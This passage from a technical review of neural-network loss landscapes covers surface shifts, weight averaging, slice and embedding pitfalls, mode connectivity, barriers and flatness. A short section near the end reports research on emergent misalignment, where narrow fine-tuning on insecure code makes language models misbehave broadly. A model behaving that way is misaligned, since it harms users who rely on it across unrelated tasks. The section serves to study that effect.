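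*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) calls the kind of region where C lies "train-only". This region contains every weight setting whose training loss is at or below a threshold and whose validation loss is above it. Computing its volume would mean integrating over the whole weight space, which is not feasible, so the paper instead measures how easily an optimiser can get into the region. Each step lowers the training loss and raises the validation loss, with the two gradients normalised separately for each block of weights so that neither dominates. The paper then repeats the procedure with the two parts of the data swapped. This method is closely related to poisoning. It gives evidence about the part of the region within reach of the starting point, but it doesn't show that the region is large, because even a small region can be easy to reach when the optimiser is directed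 towards it.

### Training and test surfaces that do not line up

Models A and C are separate solutions, but the training and validation losses can also have different minima within a single valley. Suppose a model with one weight w has training loss (w − 1)² and validation loss (w − 1.2)² + 0.1. The training loss is lowest at w = 1, where the validation loss is 0.14. The validation loss is lowest at w = 1.2, where it is 0.10 and the training loss is 0.04. Training all the way to w = 1 therefore gives a slightly worse model than starting from a larger w and stopping near 1.2.

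Izmailov and colleagues found such a shift in real networks while developing stochastic weight averaging (SWA). SWA continues SGD with a constant or cyclical learning rate and averages the weights along the way to produce the final network. For a 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, they plotted training loss and test error on the plane through the first, middle and last points of such a run. The two plots had similar shapes but were shifted relative to each other. The SGD points lay around the edge of the low region, and their average was nearer its centre.

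On the line between an ordinary SGD solution and the SWA solution, training loss was slightly lower at the SGD end, but test error was clearly lower at the SWA end. The SGD solution lay at the edge of a wide flat stretch, next to a steep rise. If the test surface is a shifted copy of the training surface, a small shift can raise the loss much more there than in the middle of the flat stretch. With the same amount of training, average accuracy was 78.5% for SGD and 79.8% for SWA. Izmailov and colleagues say that the two solutions share a basin of attraction, but their evidence is the absence of a ridge on the line between them, so "basin" here means a linearly connected set.

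The size of the shift is uncertain because the two maps show different quantities. One shows training loss, including an L2 penalty, and the other shows the share of test images misclassified. Their lowest points could differ even if both were computed on the same images. This uncertainty doesn't affect the gain in accuracy from averaging, which Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) confirm in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*. They tested averaging on seven architectures and datasets and found a mild improvement in generalisation on all of them, along with a considerable saving in training time.

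*Trajectory Soup* (2026), which averages checkpoints of language models late in training, offers a simple mathematical picture of the effect. It treats the validation loss near its lowest point θ* as a bowl,

L(θ) = L* + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The expected loss above L* then has two parts. One depends on how far the average checkpoint is from θ*, and the other on how widely the checkpoints scatter around their average. Averaging more checkpoints from the same run shrinks the second part but not the first. If the checkpoints scatter around the bottom of the training loss, a shift between the two surfaces contributes to the first part, and averaging can't remove it. The picture assumes that all the checkpoints lie in one bowl, so it doesn't apply to solutions as different as Fan and colleagues' models A and C.

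Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, give a more extreme case. They mapped training and test loss around a DenseNet-121 that SGD had trained on CIFAR-10. On a random plane, both losses were lowest very close to the trained weights. They then mapped the plane spanned by the directions in which the training loss curved most strongly upwards and downwards. At a distance of 0.2 along the downward direction, the training loss was less than a tenth of its value at the trained weights, but the test loss was large. The trained network was therefore not quite at a minimum, and the point with the lowest training loss on the plane was a much worse model. On the same kind of plane for a ResNet-56, whose downward curvature was weaker, the training loss fell only slightly.

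### Judging a solution by the shape around it

Maps of both losses show where the two disagree, but it would be more useful to recognise a bad minimiser from the training loss alone. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* suggests that this is possible for poisoned minimisers. It plots filter-normalised random slices around a normal and a poisoned minimiser, for a six-layer network on the swiss roll and for ResNet-18 on the SVHN house numbers. On both problems, the training loss rises much faster around the poisoned minimiser.

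The paper attributes this to the margin, the distance between the training points and the boundary where the network's predicted class changes. In the normal swiss-roll solution, the boundary is far from the points. In the poisoned one, many points sit on small islands of the correct class or at the tips of narrow peninsulas, so a slight change in the weights moves the boundary enough to misclassify them.

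Another experiment in the paper tests this explanation on a problem where the simple answer has a narrow margin. The data form red and blue rings that a circle can separate. Training found the circle when the gap between the innermost red and blue rings was wide. With a narrow gap, the networks instead enclosed red points separately, with boundaries away from the more numerous blue points. A preference for wide margins can thus lead training away from the simple rule.

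The slices are limited evidence about generalisation. Each is a random plane through one solution, so they don't show how far apart the solutions are or how the loss changes between them. The result may also be specific to poisoning, since Fan and colleagues' small-data solutions are flat.

A solution that looks wider in a slice can also generalise worse. Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer image network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192, and plotted training and test loss on the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp when they trained without weight decay, but with weight decay the large-batch solution looked considerably flatter than the small-batch one. The small-batch network generalised better in both cases, with test errors of 7.4% against 11.1% without weight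 decay and 6.0% against 10.2% with it.

The reversal came from the size of the weights, which hardly affects the outputs under batch normalisation. Small batches mean more steps per epoch, so weight decay shrinks the weights more, and the loss then rises sooner along the line. The difference in width therefore did not reflect what the networks had learned. On filter-normalised slices, the small-batch solutions looked somewhat flatter, in line with their lower test error, though the difference was much subtler than in the first plots.

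Li and colleagues saw the same correlation across networks of different designs. ResNet-56 had a smooth map and 5.9% test error, while a version without its shortcut connections had a rugged map and 13.3%. However, the networks with rugged maps also had higher training error, so this is not a comparison of networks that fit the training data equally well.

*Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) found that the values on some slices still explode under filter normalisation, because the method limits changes in the weights but not in each layer's outputs. *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) reports that the result also depends on which random directions are drawn.

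### Why random planes look like bowls

A random direction mixes all the principal directions of the surface, so the curvature along it is close to their average curvature. If its entries are independent standard normal numbers, the expected curvature along it is the trace of H, the sum of the curvatures along all the principal directions. Böttcher and Wheeler illustrate this with an artificial surface that curves up in 1,000 directions and down in 800, all equally strongly. The point in the middle is a saddle, but it looked like one in only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes through it. In most of the others, it looked like a minimum.

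Random planes can also hide downward curvature in trained networks. At Böttcher and Wheeler's ResNet-56 solution, the strongest upward curvature was 5,008 and the strongest downward curvature was −16.4, but a random plane showed an ordinary minimum. To check for hidden downward curvature, Li and colleagues computed the extreme curvatures across their maps. For smooth-looking surfaces such as DenseNet's, the strongest downward curvature was less than 1% as strong as the strongest upward curvature over a large area. The ratio was nearly 6% at Böttcher and Wheeler's DenseNet-121 solution, so how much a random plane hides may vary between training runs of the same architecture.

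Averaging can also hide the difference between memorising and generalising solutions. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) constructs both in a two-layer ReLU network. In the memorising solution, each training example has a hidden unit that only it activates, while in the generalising solution several examples can share a unit. The trace of H can be identical for the two, although the generalising solution has a strictly smaller norm. Random slices without normalisation would then have the same average curvature around both, so averaging over more slices would not distinguish them.

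The bowl shape also misleadingly makes solutions look like isolated points. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes it as a robust finding that solutions belong to extended regions of equal loss, but a random direction almost never runs along such a region. *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2019) shows with a toy model that, from a point inside one, the loss rises at about the same rate in every randomly chosen direction, so the region looks like a circular well.

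### Embeddings are not slices

Some well-known pictures of good and bad minimisers are embeddings rather than slices. An embedding method draws each weight setting as a dot and is designed to keep similar settings close together. The space between dots does not represent any weights, so it cannot show a loss, a barrier or a width. The picture of SGD passing among poisoned minimisers in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* is an embedding made with t-SNE. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) warns that t-SNE preserves only local information, not global distances.

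Horoi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, used a different method, PHATE, which is better at keeping continuous paths unbroken. PHATE converts the distances between points into the probabilities of a random walk, runs the walk for several steps, and places two points close together if walks from them tend to end in the same places. To generate the points, they moved the weights from a minimiser in a random filter-normalised direction, by 0.25 to 1 times the size of the weights. They then retrained with the original optimiser for 40 or 50 epochs and recorded the weights after each epoch.

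One study compared three kinds of minimiser in image networks for CIFAR-10. "Good" minimisers, trained with weight decay and data augmentation, reached about 95% test accuracy, while "bad" ones, trained without either, reached about 85%. A third, memorising minimiser fitted completely random labels. After a jump from the good minimiser, the paths went straight back, so the embedding looks like a star. After a jump from the bad minimiser, they first moved outwards and only sometimes returned. Small jumps from the memorising minimiser also led outwards, while larger ones led back with some sideways movement.

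This suggests that good minimisers attract nearby training runs more strongly, but weight decay could also explain the result. If retraining used each network's original settings throughout, only the good minimiser had weight decay to pull its weights back. And the memorising network was fitted to random labels, so it isn't a second solution to the original problem.

Horoi and colleagues also tested how well such samples predict generalisation. They sorted 108 networks into five groups by test loss and trained simple classifiers to predict the group from training losses and accuracies around each solution. Accuracy was 30.1% with samples from a three-dimensional grid (the equivalent of an ordinary slice), 31.8% with samples along many separate random directions, and 39.2% with samples from the retraining paths, compared with 20% for guessing. The last two figures have standard errors of about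 four percentage points, so the difference between them may be due to chance. Classifiers using the retraining paths also predicted whether a network had trained with augmentation (72.1%, against 50% for guessing) and how much weight decay it had used (58.2%, against 33%). Both affect test loss, so the classifiers may have predicted the test-loss group partly by detecting how the network was trained.

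An embedding also depends on its settings. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four small networks on MNIST with SGD and with a quasi-Newton method, which also uses estimates of curvature. The quasi-Newton solutions had much lower training loss and were overfitted in three of the four networks. One embedding placed them and the SGD solutions in two clearly separate clusters, which disappeared with other measures of similarity or with a linear projection. The clusters appeared because the quasi-Newton weights lay further from a common centre, in no particular direction, and only the similarity measure used in that embedding was sensitive to this difference. Someone who saw only that embedding might conclude that the two methods end in two distant places.

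### What a slice has to report

It is easy to read too much into a slice, in either direction. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) plots the loss on a plane through three independently trained networks. The straight line between each pair crosses high loss, but curved paths of low loss connect such networks, so a ridge on the plane shows only that the straight path crosses high loss.

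Choosing the right plane can also produce almost any picture of the loss. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) optimised the position of a slice so that the loss on it met arbitrary requirements. *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2019) then proved that every smooth low-dimensional pattern occurs somewhere in the loss surface of any large enough network, whatever the dataset. The theory also predicts that these patterns carry over to the test set, so a pattern that appears in both the training and test loss may still be atypical.

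Researchers can use a slice to support a claim about generalisation only if they explain how they chose the plane, and for random planes they should show several draws. They also need to give the scale of the axes in weight space, the normalisation, and how they handled batch-normalisation statistics. They should identify any marked points that lie off the plane, because the slice doesn't show the loss at those points. Izmailov and colleagues did this for the intermediate steps of their SGD runs.

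Most importantly, the training and validation losses should be plotted on the same grid and calculated with the same formula. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Training for Collaborative Flat Optima Recovery in Deep Learning* (2025) comes close, with separate maps of training loss, test loss and test error for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each at two levels of zoom. Fan and colleagues' figure does this only indirectly. Its full-data map works as a validation map for model C but not for model A. They also do not describe how they built the plane. A map of the loss on the 10,000 MNIST test images over the same plane would have allowed the same comparison for all three models.

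## Barriers and paths between solutions

Two solutions lie in different basins, in the linear-connectivity sense, if there is a barrier between them, meaning that the loss rises along the straight line joining them. In some language models, solutions separated by such barriers behave differently. But curved paths usually lead around the barriers, and the few direct measurements do not show a ridge separating solutions that generalise from those that do not.

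### Barrier height and convexity gap

The barrier height BH(θ1, θ2) is the largest rise of the loss, on the straight line between two weight settings θ1 and θ2, above the mix of their own losses. Juneja and colleagues added the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of that line:

CG(θ1, θ2) = max over γ and β of BH(γθ1 + (1 − γ)θ2, βθ1 + (1 − β)θ2),

where γ and β run from 0 to 1.

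Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.40, 0.20, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.40, and changes linearly in between. The barrier height is zero, because the loss never exceeds its value at the endpoints, 0.40. But the loss rises from 0.20 at the second point to 0.35 at the third before falling back to 0.20 at the fourth, so the convexity gap is 0.15.

If both ends of the line have the lowest possible training loss, the two measures agree, because no point on the line can have a lower loss. The convexity gap matters for validation loss, which can fall part of the way along the line.

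Other studies use slightly different formulas. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) subtracts the plain average of the two endpoint losses from the highest loss on the line. If the loss rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6, this gives a barrier of 0.2, although there is no ridge and BH is zero. Some studies measure the error rate instead of the loss. Because of these differences, barrier heights from different papers are often not comparable.

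### Language models in separate basins

BERT is a language model that Google pretrained on a large amount of text. Researchers fine-tune it for a task by training it further on examples of that task. Juneja and colleagues compared 100 copies fine-tuned on MNLI and 100 fine-tuned on QQP. All copies started from the same pretrained weights. The random seed determined only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

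In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Checking whether the sentences share words often works, but this shortcut fails for "the doctor called the lawyer" and "the lawyer called the doctor". HANS is a test set of sentence pairs on which such shortcuts fail. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions are duplicates, and the corresponding test set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with reordered words.

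Juneja and colleagues computed the validation loss on 512 examples at steps of one tenth along the line between each pair of models. They then grouped the models by their convexity gaps. On both tasks, the models formed two clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and higher ones between them. The table gives the mean scores, where F1 is a measure that combines missed duplicates and false alarms.

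| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI validation set, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS word-overlap pairs, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP validation set, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |

The 12 models in the smaller MNLI cluster relied on shared words regardless of their order. Models in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar, but they tended to use a different shortcut, accepting any second sentence that was a grammatical unit of the first. Neither cluster had fully learned the task, and the larger cluster's 30.1% accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing.

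Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a tiny box around the weights. It predicted accuracy on HANS poorly, and cluster membership predicted it much better. Clusters based on the convexity gap correlated more strongly with HANS accuracy (−0.65, even with only 256 examples) than clusters based on barrier height (−0.49). But clusters based on the distance between the weights were about as predictive, so the barriers may partly reflect how far apart the runs had moved.

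Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to see whether the weaker models only needed more training. Weaker models near the edge of their cluster drifted towards the larger cluster, but those near the centre moved further into their own. This shows that some runs stay trapped during three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. Larger steps might still free them, as they did in some of the warm-start experiments.

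The main analysis uses validation loss, but on MNLI, convexity gaps in the training loss were also strongly related to accuracy on HANS. Still, these barriers do not separate memorising from generalising solutions, because both MNLI clusters do well on held-out data from the same source and differ greatly only on data from a different source.

On QQP, the two clusters may differ more in general quality than in strategy, since the gap between them was 7 standard deviations on the ordinary validation set and only 2.4 on PAWS-QQP. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, barriers separated only one of 48 models from the rest, and that model did best on sentences from new sources. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters and did better on HANS. Fine-tuning thus does not always produce separate basins, and pretraining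 seems to affect whether they appear.

### Curved paths around a barrier

Two solutions can be connected by a low-loss path even when the loss rises along the straight line between them. As *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recounts, researchers expected different training runs to end at isolated low points until 2018, when two groups found simple paths between them with essentially zero training loss. One group, Garipov and colleagues, used a path with a single bend, which runs straight from solution A to a third parameter setting C and then straight to solution B. They trained C until the loss was low along both segments.

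The other group, Draxler and colleagues, used a chain of intermediate points, as described in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025). The points start on the straight line between the two solutions and move as if connected by springs, while each also moves sideways to lower its loss. If the loss between two neighbours is still too high, the algorithm adds another point there.

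Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected*, build a path between two solutions step by step. They move one solution slightly towards the other, rescale each moved layer's weights to restore their spread, train for a few steps and rescale again. The method produced low-loss paths for two convolutional image networks and a small transformer. In the harder cases, they had to move the layers one at a time in a carefully chosen order.

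The title of that paper is stronger than its experiments can support. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) points out that such experiments connect only typical solutions found by gradient methods. A poisoned solution is not typical in this sense. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that exact global minima are hard to find in practice, so the endpoints of the paths are also only approximate minimisers.

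*Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* tested somewhat more varied pairs of networks than is typical by changing the training recipe. It connected a reference network to six variants, including one trained with batches of 4,000 images, one with much weaker weight decay, one with larger initial weights and one without data augmentation. It found curves of high validation accuracy to all six, so training choices that affect generalisation don't necessarily lead to disconnected regions. However, all six variants were trained in the ordinary way on correct labels.

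### Validation loss along a path of low training loss

Searches for a path usually lower only the training loss. A toy model shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model with weights u and v predicts u²·x1 + v²·x2 and is trained on a single example, the input (1, 1) with target 1. The training loss is zero on the circle u² + v² = 1. Suppose also that the true rule is x1, so the validation input (1, 0) has target 1.

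The weight settings (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both follow the true rule. The straight line between them passes through (0, 0), where the model predicts 0 and the training loss is 1. A half circle between them avoids this barrier and keeps the training loss at zero, but its midpoint is (0, 1), where the model predicts x2 instead of x1. At that point the model outputs 0 on the validation input, giving a squared error of 1, compared with 0 at both ends of the path.

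In the same model, the training loss has a barrier on the straight line from the good minimiser (1, 0) to the bad minimiser (0, 1), peaking at 0.25 in the middle. Along the quarter circle between them, the training loss stays at zero while the validation loss climbs from 0 to 1. Two minimisers can therefore belong to a connected set of minimisers despite a barrier on the straight line between them, even when they generalise very differently.

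Juneja and colleagues found something similar with BERT. They built a curve between an MNLI model that did well on HANS and one that did badly, keeping the loss on ordinary MNLI data almost constant. The HANS loss had peaks along this curve. On the straight line between the two models, the MNLI loss had a peak and the HANS loss had none. They concluded that gradient descent finds the better models although the connected low-loss region around them contains many models that rely on shortcuts.

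A path can also pass through better models. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) connected two small GPT-2 language models that they had trained, one with AdamW and the other with Muon. AdamW is a variant of Adam with a separate weight-decay step, and Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, with roughly equal strength in all directions. Along the path, the validation loss on text from the training source stayed close to a weighted average of the losses at the two ends, but on text from another source it fell below that average. The loss on held-out or changed data can therefore rise or fall while the loss that defines the path hardly changes.

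### Barriers from the order of the neurons

Some barriers arise between networks that compute the same function. For example, a network with two ReLU hidden units computes |x| if its input weights are 1 and −1 and both output weights are 1. Swapping the two units changes the input weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Halfway between the two settings, both input weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 everywhere. If the training inputs are 1 and −1, both with target 1, the training loss at this midpoint is 1. Reordering one network's units before interpolating removes the barrier, because the two weight settings then coincide.

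The hidden units in a layer of n units can be ordered in n! ways. Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2021 that SGD solutions usually have no barrier between them after suitable reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues developed practical methods for finding a good ordering. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, describe the experimental support for the proposal as extensive. However, the proposal does not hold in every case, and a failure to find an ordering that removes the barrier is hard to interpret because the algorithms do not check every ordering.

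Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, have other symmetries besides reordering. One can rotate some of their internal signals and undo the rotation later without changing the output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses these additional symmetries to reduce or remove the barriers between models. Zhang, Kim and colleagues applied that paper's alignment method to GPT-2 models trained on five text collections and still found a barrier. For pairs trained with the same optimiser, the barrier in validation loss was between 0.18 and 0.45 on a straight path, and between 0.01 and 0.06 on a path with one bend.

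Differences in the order of units probably do not explain the BERT clusters. Juneja and colleagues used an algorithm to look for a reordering of the units within each attention head (a part of the network that combines information from different words) that would match them better between models, but the best match it found was the original order. This is plausible because all the models started from the same pretrained weights.

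### Theorems on connected minimisers

Wide networks have spare units, and these make it possible to construct a path. Suppose solution A uses only the first half of the hidden units in a two-layer network and solution B only the second half. Starting from A, one can build the path as follows:

1. Change the input weights of the second half to those of B. The output weights of these units are still zero, so the network's predictions stay the same.
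2. Multiply A's output weights by 1 − t and B's by t, and raise t from 0 to 1. For every input, the network then outputs (1 − t)·f_A + t·f_B, where f_A and f_B are the outputs of the two solutions.
3. Set the input weights of the first half to zero, which no longer affects anything.

On each training example f_A and f_B both equal the target, so their mix does too, and the training loss stays at zero. Squared loss is convex in the output, so the squared validation loss in the second step never exceeds the same mix of the losses at the two ends. This construction therefore has no barrier in either loss, even if A memorises and B generalises.

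The difficult step is freeing half of the units, which Zhang, Kim and colleagues do for solutions whose weights satisfy the size limit that a given optimiser imposes. For Muon, they merge hidden units that are active on the same training examples and have output weights of the same sign, which leaves every training output unchanged. The theorem covers only the training loss. Merging may change the validation loss, because two units that are active on the same training examples can be active on different new inputs.

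For Muon, the theorem requires at least 4P hidden units, where P is the number of on-off patterns a unit can have over the training set. P can grow as fast as the number of examples raised to the power of the data's dimension. For ordinary image data, the required number of units is far larger than in any real network, so the theorem shows that connectedness is possible in principle but doesn't explain the paths people find in practice.

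*Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* studies deeper networks and assumes that the solutions are robust. One version assumes training with dropout, which randomly switches off units. Another assumes that the network tolerates noise, and shows that a low-loss path of ten straight segments connects two such solutions. These assumptions suit ordinary solutions better than poisoned ones, whose loss rises quickly when the weights change.

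Narrow networks can have disconnected sets of minimisers. Zhang, Kim and colleagues construct a dataset for a network with two hidden units on which the solutions allowed by AdamW's size limit and those allowed by Muon's lie in disconnected parts of the zero-loss set. Every path between the two parts reaches a loss of at least ½, where the loss is half the squared error. The example has no validation data, so it cannot show which part generalises better, but it shows that an optimiser's implicit bias can determine which of two disconnected sets training ends in.

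*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) links the number of separate pieces in the set of minima to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the loss unchanged.

### Direct measurements between good and bad solutions

Few studies measure paths between solutions that differ clearly in how well they generalise. The most direct, *Deep Networks on Toroids* (Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues, 2022), compared three kinds of solution to the same training data. SGD with momentum produced the ordinary solutions. Replicated SGD, which trains several copies of the network while pulling them together, produced flatter and typically more accurate ones. The method of Liu and colleagues, which fits random labels before the true ones, produced solutions that generalised poorly. All three kinds had a training error (the share of misclassified training images) below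 1%.

Pittorino and colleagues tested a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and the larger VGG16, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 as data. They rescaled the units in each pair of networks to a standard size and reordered them so that they matched across the two networks. They then followed the shortest path between the rescaled networks and recorded the highest training error along it. They did this for five pairs of each type.

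The barriers had the same general ranking across networks and datasets:

- They were lowest between two of the flat solutions.
- They were somewhat higher between a flat and an ordinary solution, or between two ordinary ones.
- They were higher again between a bad solution and either of the better kinds.
- They were highest between two bad solutions.

The measurements are consistent with flat solutions lying close together near the centre and sharper ones branching off in many directions, a structure Pittorino and colleagues compare to an octopus. They fit less well with a single ridge surrounding the good solutions, because we would then expect low barriers among the bad solutions outside it. In VGG16, even two flat solutions had a barrier of about 20% training error between them, so a barrier does not identify a bad solution.

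Adding a single bend in the path removed most of these barriers. Pittorino and colleagues trained the midpoint between two aligned networks for 300 epochs and connected it to both ends. In most cases the training error then stayed at zero, including on paths between good and bad solutions, and in VGG16 it stayed below 0.1% for every type of pair. The trained midpoint was usually closer to the flatter of the two solutions.

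In networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, large barriers remained even on the improved paths, especially in a convolutional network. The bad solutions in that network had a test error of 50.5%, against 46.7% for ordinary ones. Poisoning can produce a much larger difference, so the results may not carry over to poisoned solutions. The barriers are also in training error, so they do not show how test error changes along the paths. Pittorino and colleagues mapped both errors on the same plane for one pair of solutions, one flat and one bad, but did not follow test error along the bent paths.

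Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, studied the shape of the whole solution set in a small network with one hidden layer. When the training set was nearly too large for gradient descent to fit, the solution set had narrow spikes joined by complicated paths through a confined region. With far fewer examples than weights, it was star-shaped and flat in the middle. The main experiments used random labels, so all these solutions memorise the training data. Memorising solutions can therefore form a connected set of their own. This is compatible with the high barriers between Pittorino and colleagues' bad solutions, because the connecting paths need not be straight.

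### Solutions that rely on different features

A network can also do well on ordinary test data for the wrong reason. Lubana and colleagues put a small box into each CIFAR-10 image, at a position that depended on the class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box and ignore the object. Networks trained without boxes used the object and did equally well on images with boxes, so both kinds of network were minimisers on those images. Moving the box to a random place sharply reduced the accuracy of the networks that relied on it.

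Lubana and colleagues looked for a curve of the form

(1 − t)²·θ1 + 2t(1 − t)·θ12 + t²·θ2,

where they trained the middle setting θ12 to keep the loss low. They found such curves easily. Straight lines had barriers, even after reordering the units. Along the curves, accuracy on images with boxes stayed high while accuracy on images with randomly placed boxes changed, so the network switched from one feature to the other on the way. These results are for accuracy on test images.

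They conjectured that two solutions rely on different features if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after allowing for symmetries. They also note that the converse is false. In the two-weight linear model introduced at the start, (1, 1) and (2, 0) use the inputs differently but have no barrier between them. So the absence of a barrier is weak evidence that two networks work the same way.

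To test the idea, they took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. For a network whose training set had boxes in 60% of the images, ordinary fine-tuning gave 75.7% accuracy on clean images. But when they swapped the object and kept the box, the network still chose the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. A second method raised the loss on the straight line back to the old solution and trained the network to represent images with and without boxes similarly. This reduced the rate to 8.75%, with 74.1% accuracy on clean images. Both parts of the method mattered, so the barrier alone does not explain the improvement.

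*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) trained adapters, small sets of weights added to a language model, on the same task in English and in other languages. It then measured performance in each other language along the line between that language's adapter and the English one. There was no barrier for sentence inference and question answering, where the English adapter already worked well in the other language, but there was one for mathematics. Like the BERT results, this links barriers to different behaviour, although here the two adapters had different training data.

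Fine-tuning a language model on narrow data, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. A narrow solution would fit the same examples but behave well elsewhere. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset, and none gave better behaviour elsewhere at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that ordinary training reaches the broadly misaligned solution much more easily than a narrow one. It doesn't rule out a narrow solution, because changing the schedule explores only a small part of weight space.

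*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. Their weights had changed in similar directions, and the models were linearly connected. Different narrow datasets thus seem to lead to the same general solution or closely related ones. Since these models all misbehave broadly, the result does not show whether a barrier separates them from a narrow solution.

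### Why training does not wander along the paths

Although low-loss paths connect many solutions, the noise in SGD rarely carries the weights along them, away from a good solution and perhaps into a bad one. Di Carlo and colleagues offer a reason, using the example of a valley whose loss is ½·g(y)·x², where y is the position along the valley and x the position across it. The floor, x = 0, has zero loss everywhere, but the walls are steeper where g is larger. Noise keeps pushing the weights off the floor, and the slope that pushes them back also pushes them towards where the walls are less steep.

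The average effect is the same as if the valley floor had height T·ln g(y), where T is the noise strength. If g is four times as large in the middle of the valley as at the ends, the middle acts as though it were about 1.39·T higher than the ends. The effect disappears without noise. In SGD, T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Di Carlo and colleagues call such an obstacle an entropic barrier.

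One study measured training loss and curvature along curved paths between image networks trained on CIFAR-10. The loss was flat or even lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply towards the middle. The study then started SGD at points along a path and moved the weights back onto the path after every 15 steps. The weights drifted to the nearer end, even where this slightly raised the loss. Smaller batches and larger learning rates sped up the drift, as expected if SGD noise pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Without being moved back, the weights left the path in other directions, so the experiment isolates the push along the path and does not reproduce ordinary training.

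Early training strongly influences which region a run ends in. Following a method of Frankle and colleagues, Di Carlo and colleagues trained two copies of a network identically for the first k epochs and then gave them the data in different orders. The loss barrier on the straight line between the final networks fell quickly as k increased. The bump in curvature persisted to larger k, which suggests that the low-loss region is determined before the run becomes confined within it.

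Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that entropic barriers may also keep SGD away from overfitted solutions. They did not test this, and all their paths ran between ordinary solutions. A test would need a path from an ordinary solution to a memorising or poisoned one, with training loss, validation loss and curvature measured at the same points. If curvature rose steadily towards the bad solution, SGD's noise would push training back to the ordinary one. Around the flat solutions that Fan and colleagues found with small training sets, the noise could instead push training towards the bad one.

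## Measurements of flatness and basin volume

SGD noise can steer training towards generalising solutions only if those solutions are flatter than the ones that generalise poorly. Researchers have mainly measured flatness by computing the curvature of the training loss at the minimiser or by estimating how much of the surrounding weight space has a low loss.

### Curvature at a minimiser

The Hessian is the matrix H of second derivatives of the training loss. At a minimiser the slope is zero, so a small step of length s along a unit vector v raises the loss by about ½·s²·vᵀHv. The eigenvectors of H are the principal directions of the loss surface, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector.

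The Hessian of the loss has as many eigenvalues as the network has weights, so comparing two minimisers requires summarising their eigenvalues. Common summaries are the largest eigenvalue, the trace (the sum of all eigenvalues) and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If the loss is exactly quadratic, the eigenvalues also give the volume of the region where the loss is within c of its minimum. This region is an ellipsoid that extends √(2c/λᵢ) from the minimiser along the direction with eigenvalue λᵢ. Its volume is proportional to the product of these distances, so it is infinite if any eigenvalue is zero.

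The Hessian of an overparameterised network's loss has many zero eigenvalues. Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, explains why, for squared loss and one output per example. At a perfect fit, the Hessian of the summed loss is 2GGᵀ, where each column of G is the gradient of the network's output on one training example. With N weights and k examples, at most k eigenvalues can be nonzero, so at least N − k directions are flat. More directions are flat if some columns are linear combinations of others, which tends to happen when the network discards information that distinguishes the training inputs. Sets of minimisers generally extend to infinity, so Hebbar compares their dimensions instead of their volumes. However, in networks with about 20 weights, trained on four examples, dimension was a poor predictor of which solution training found.

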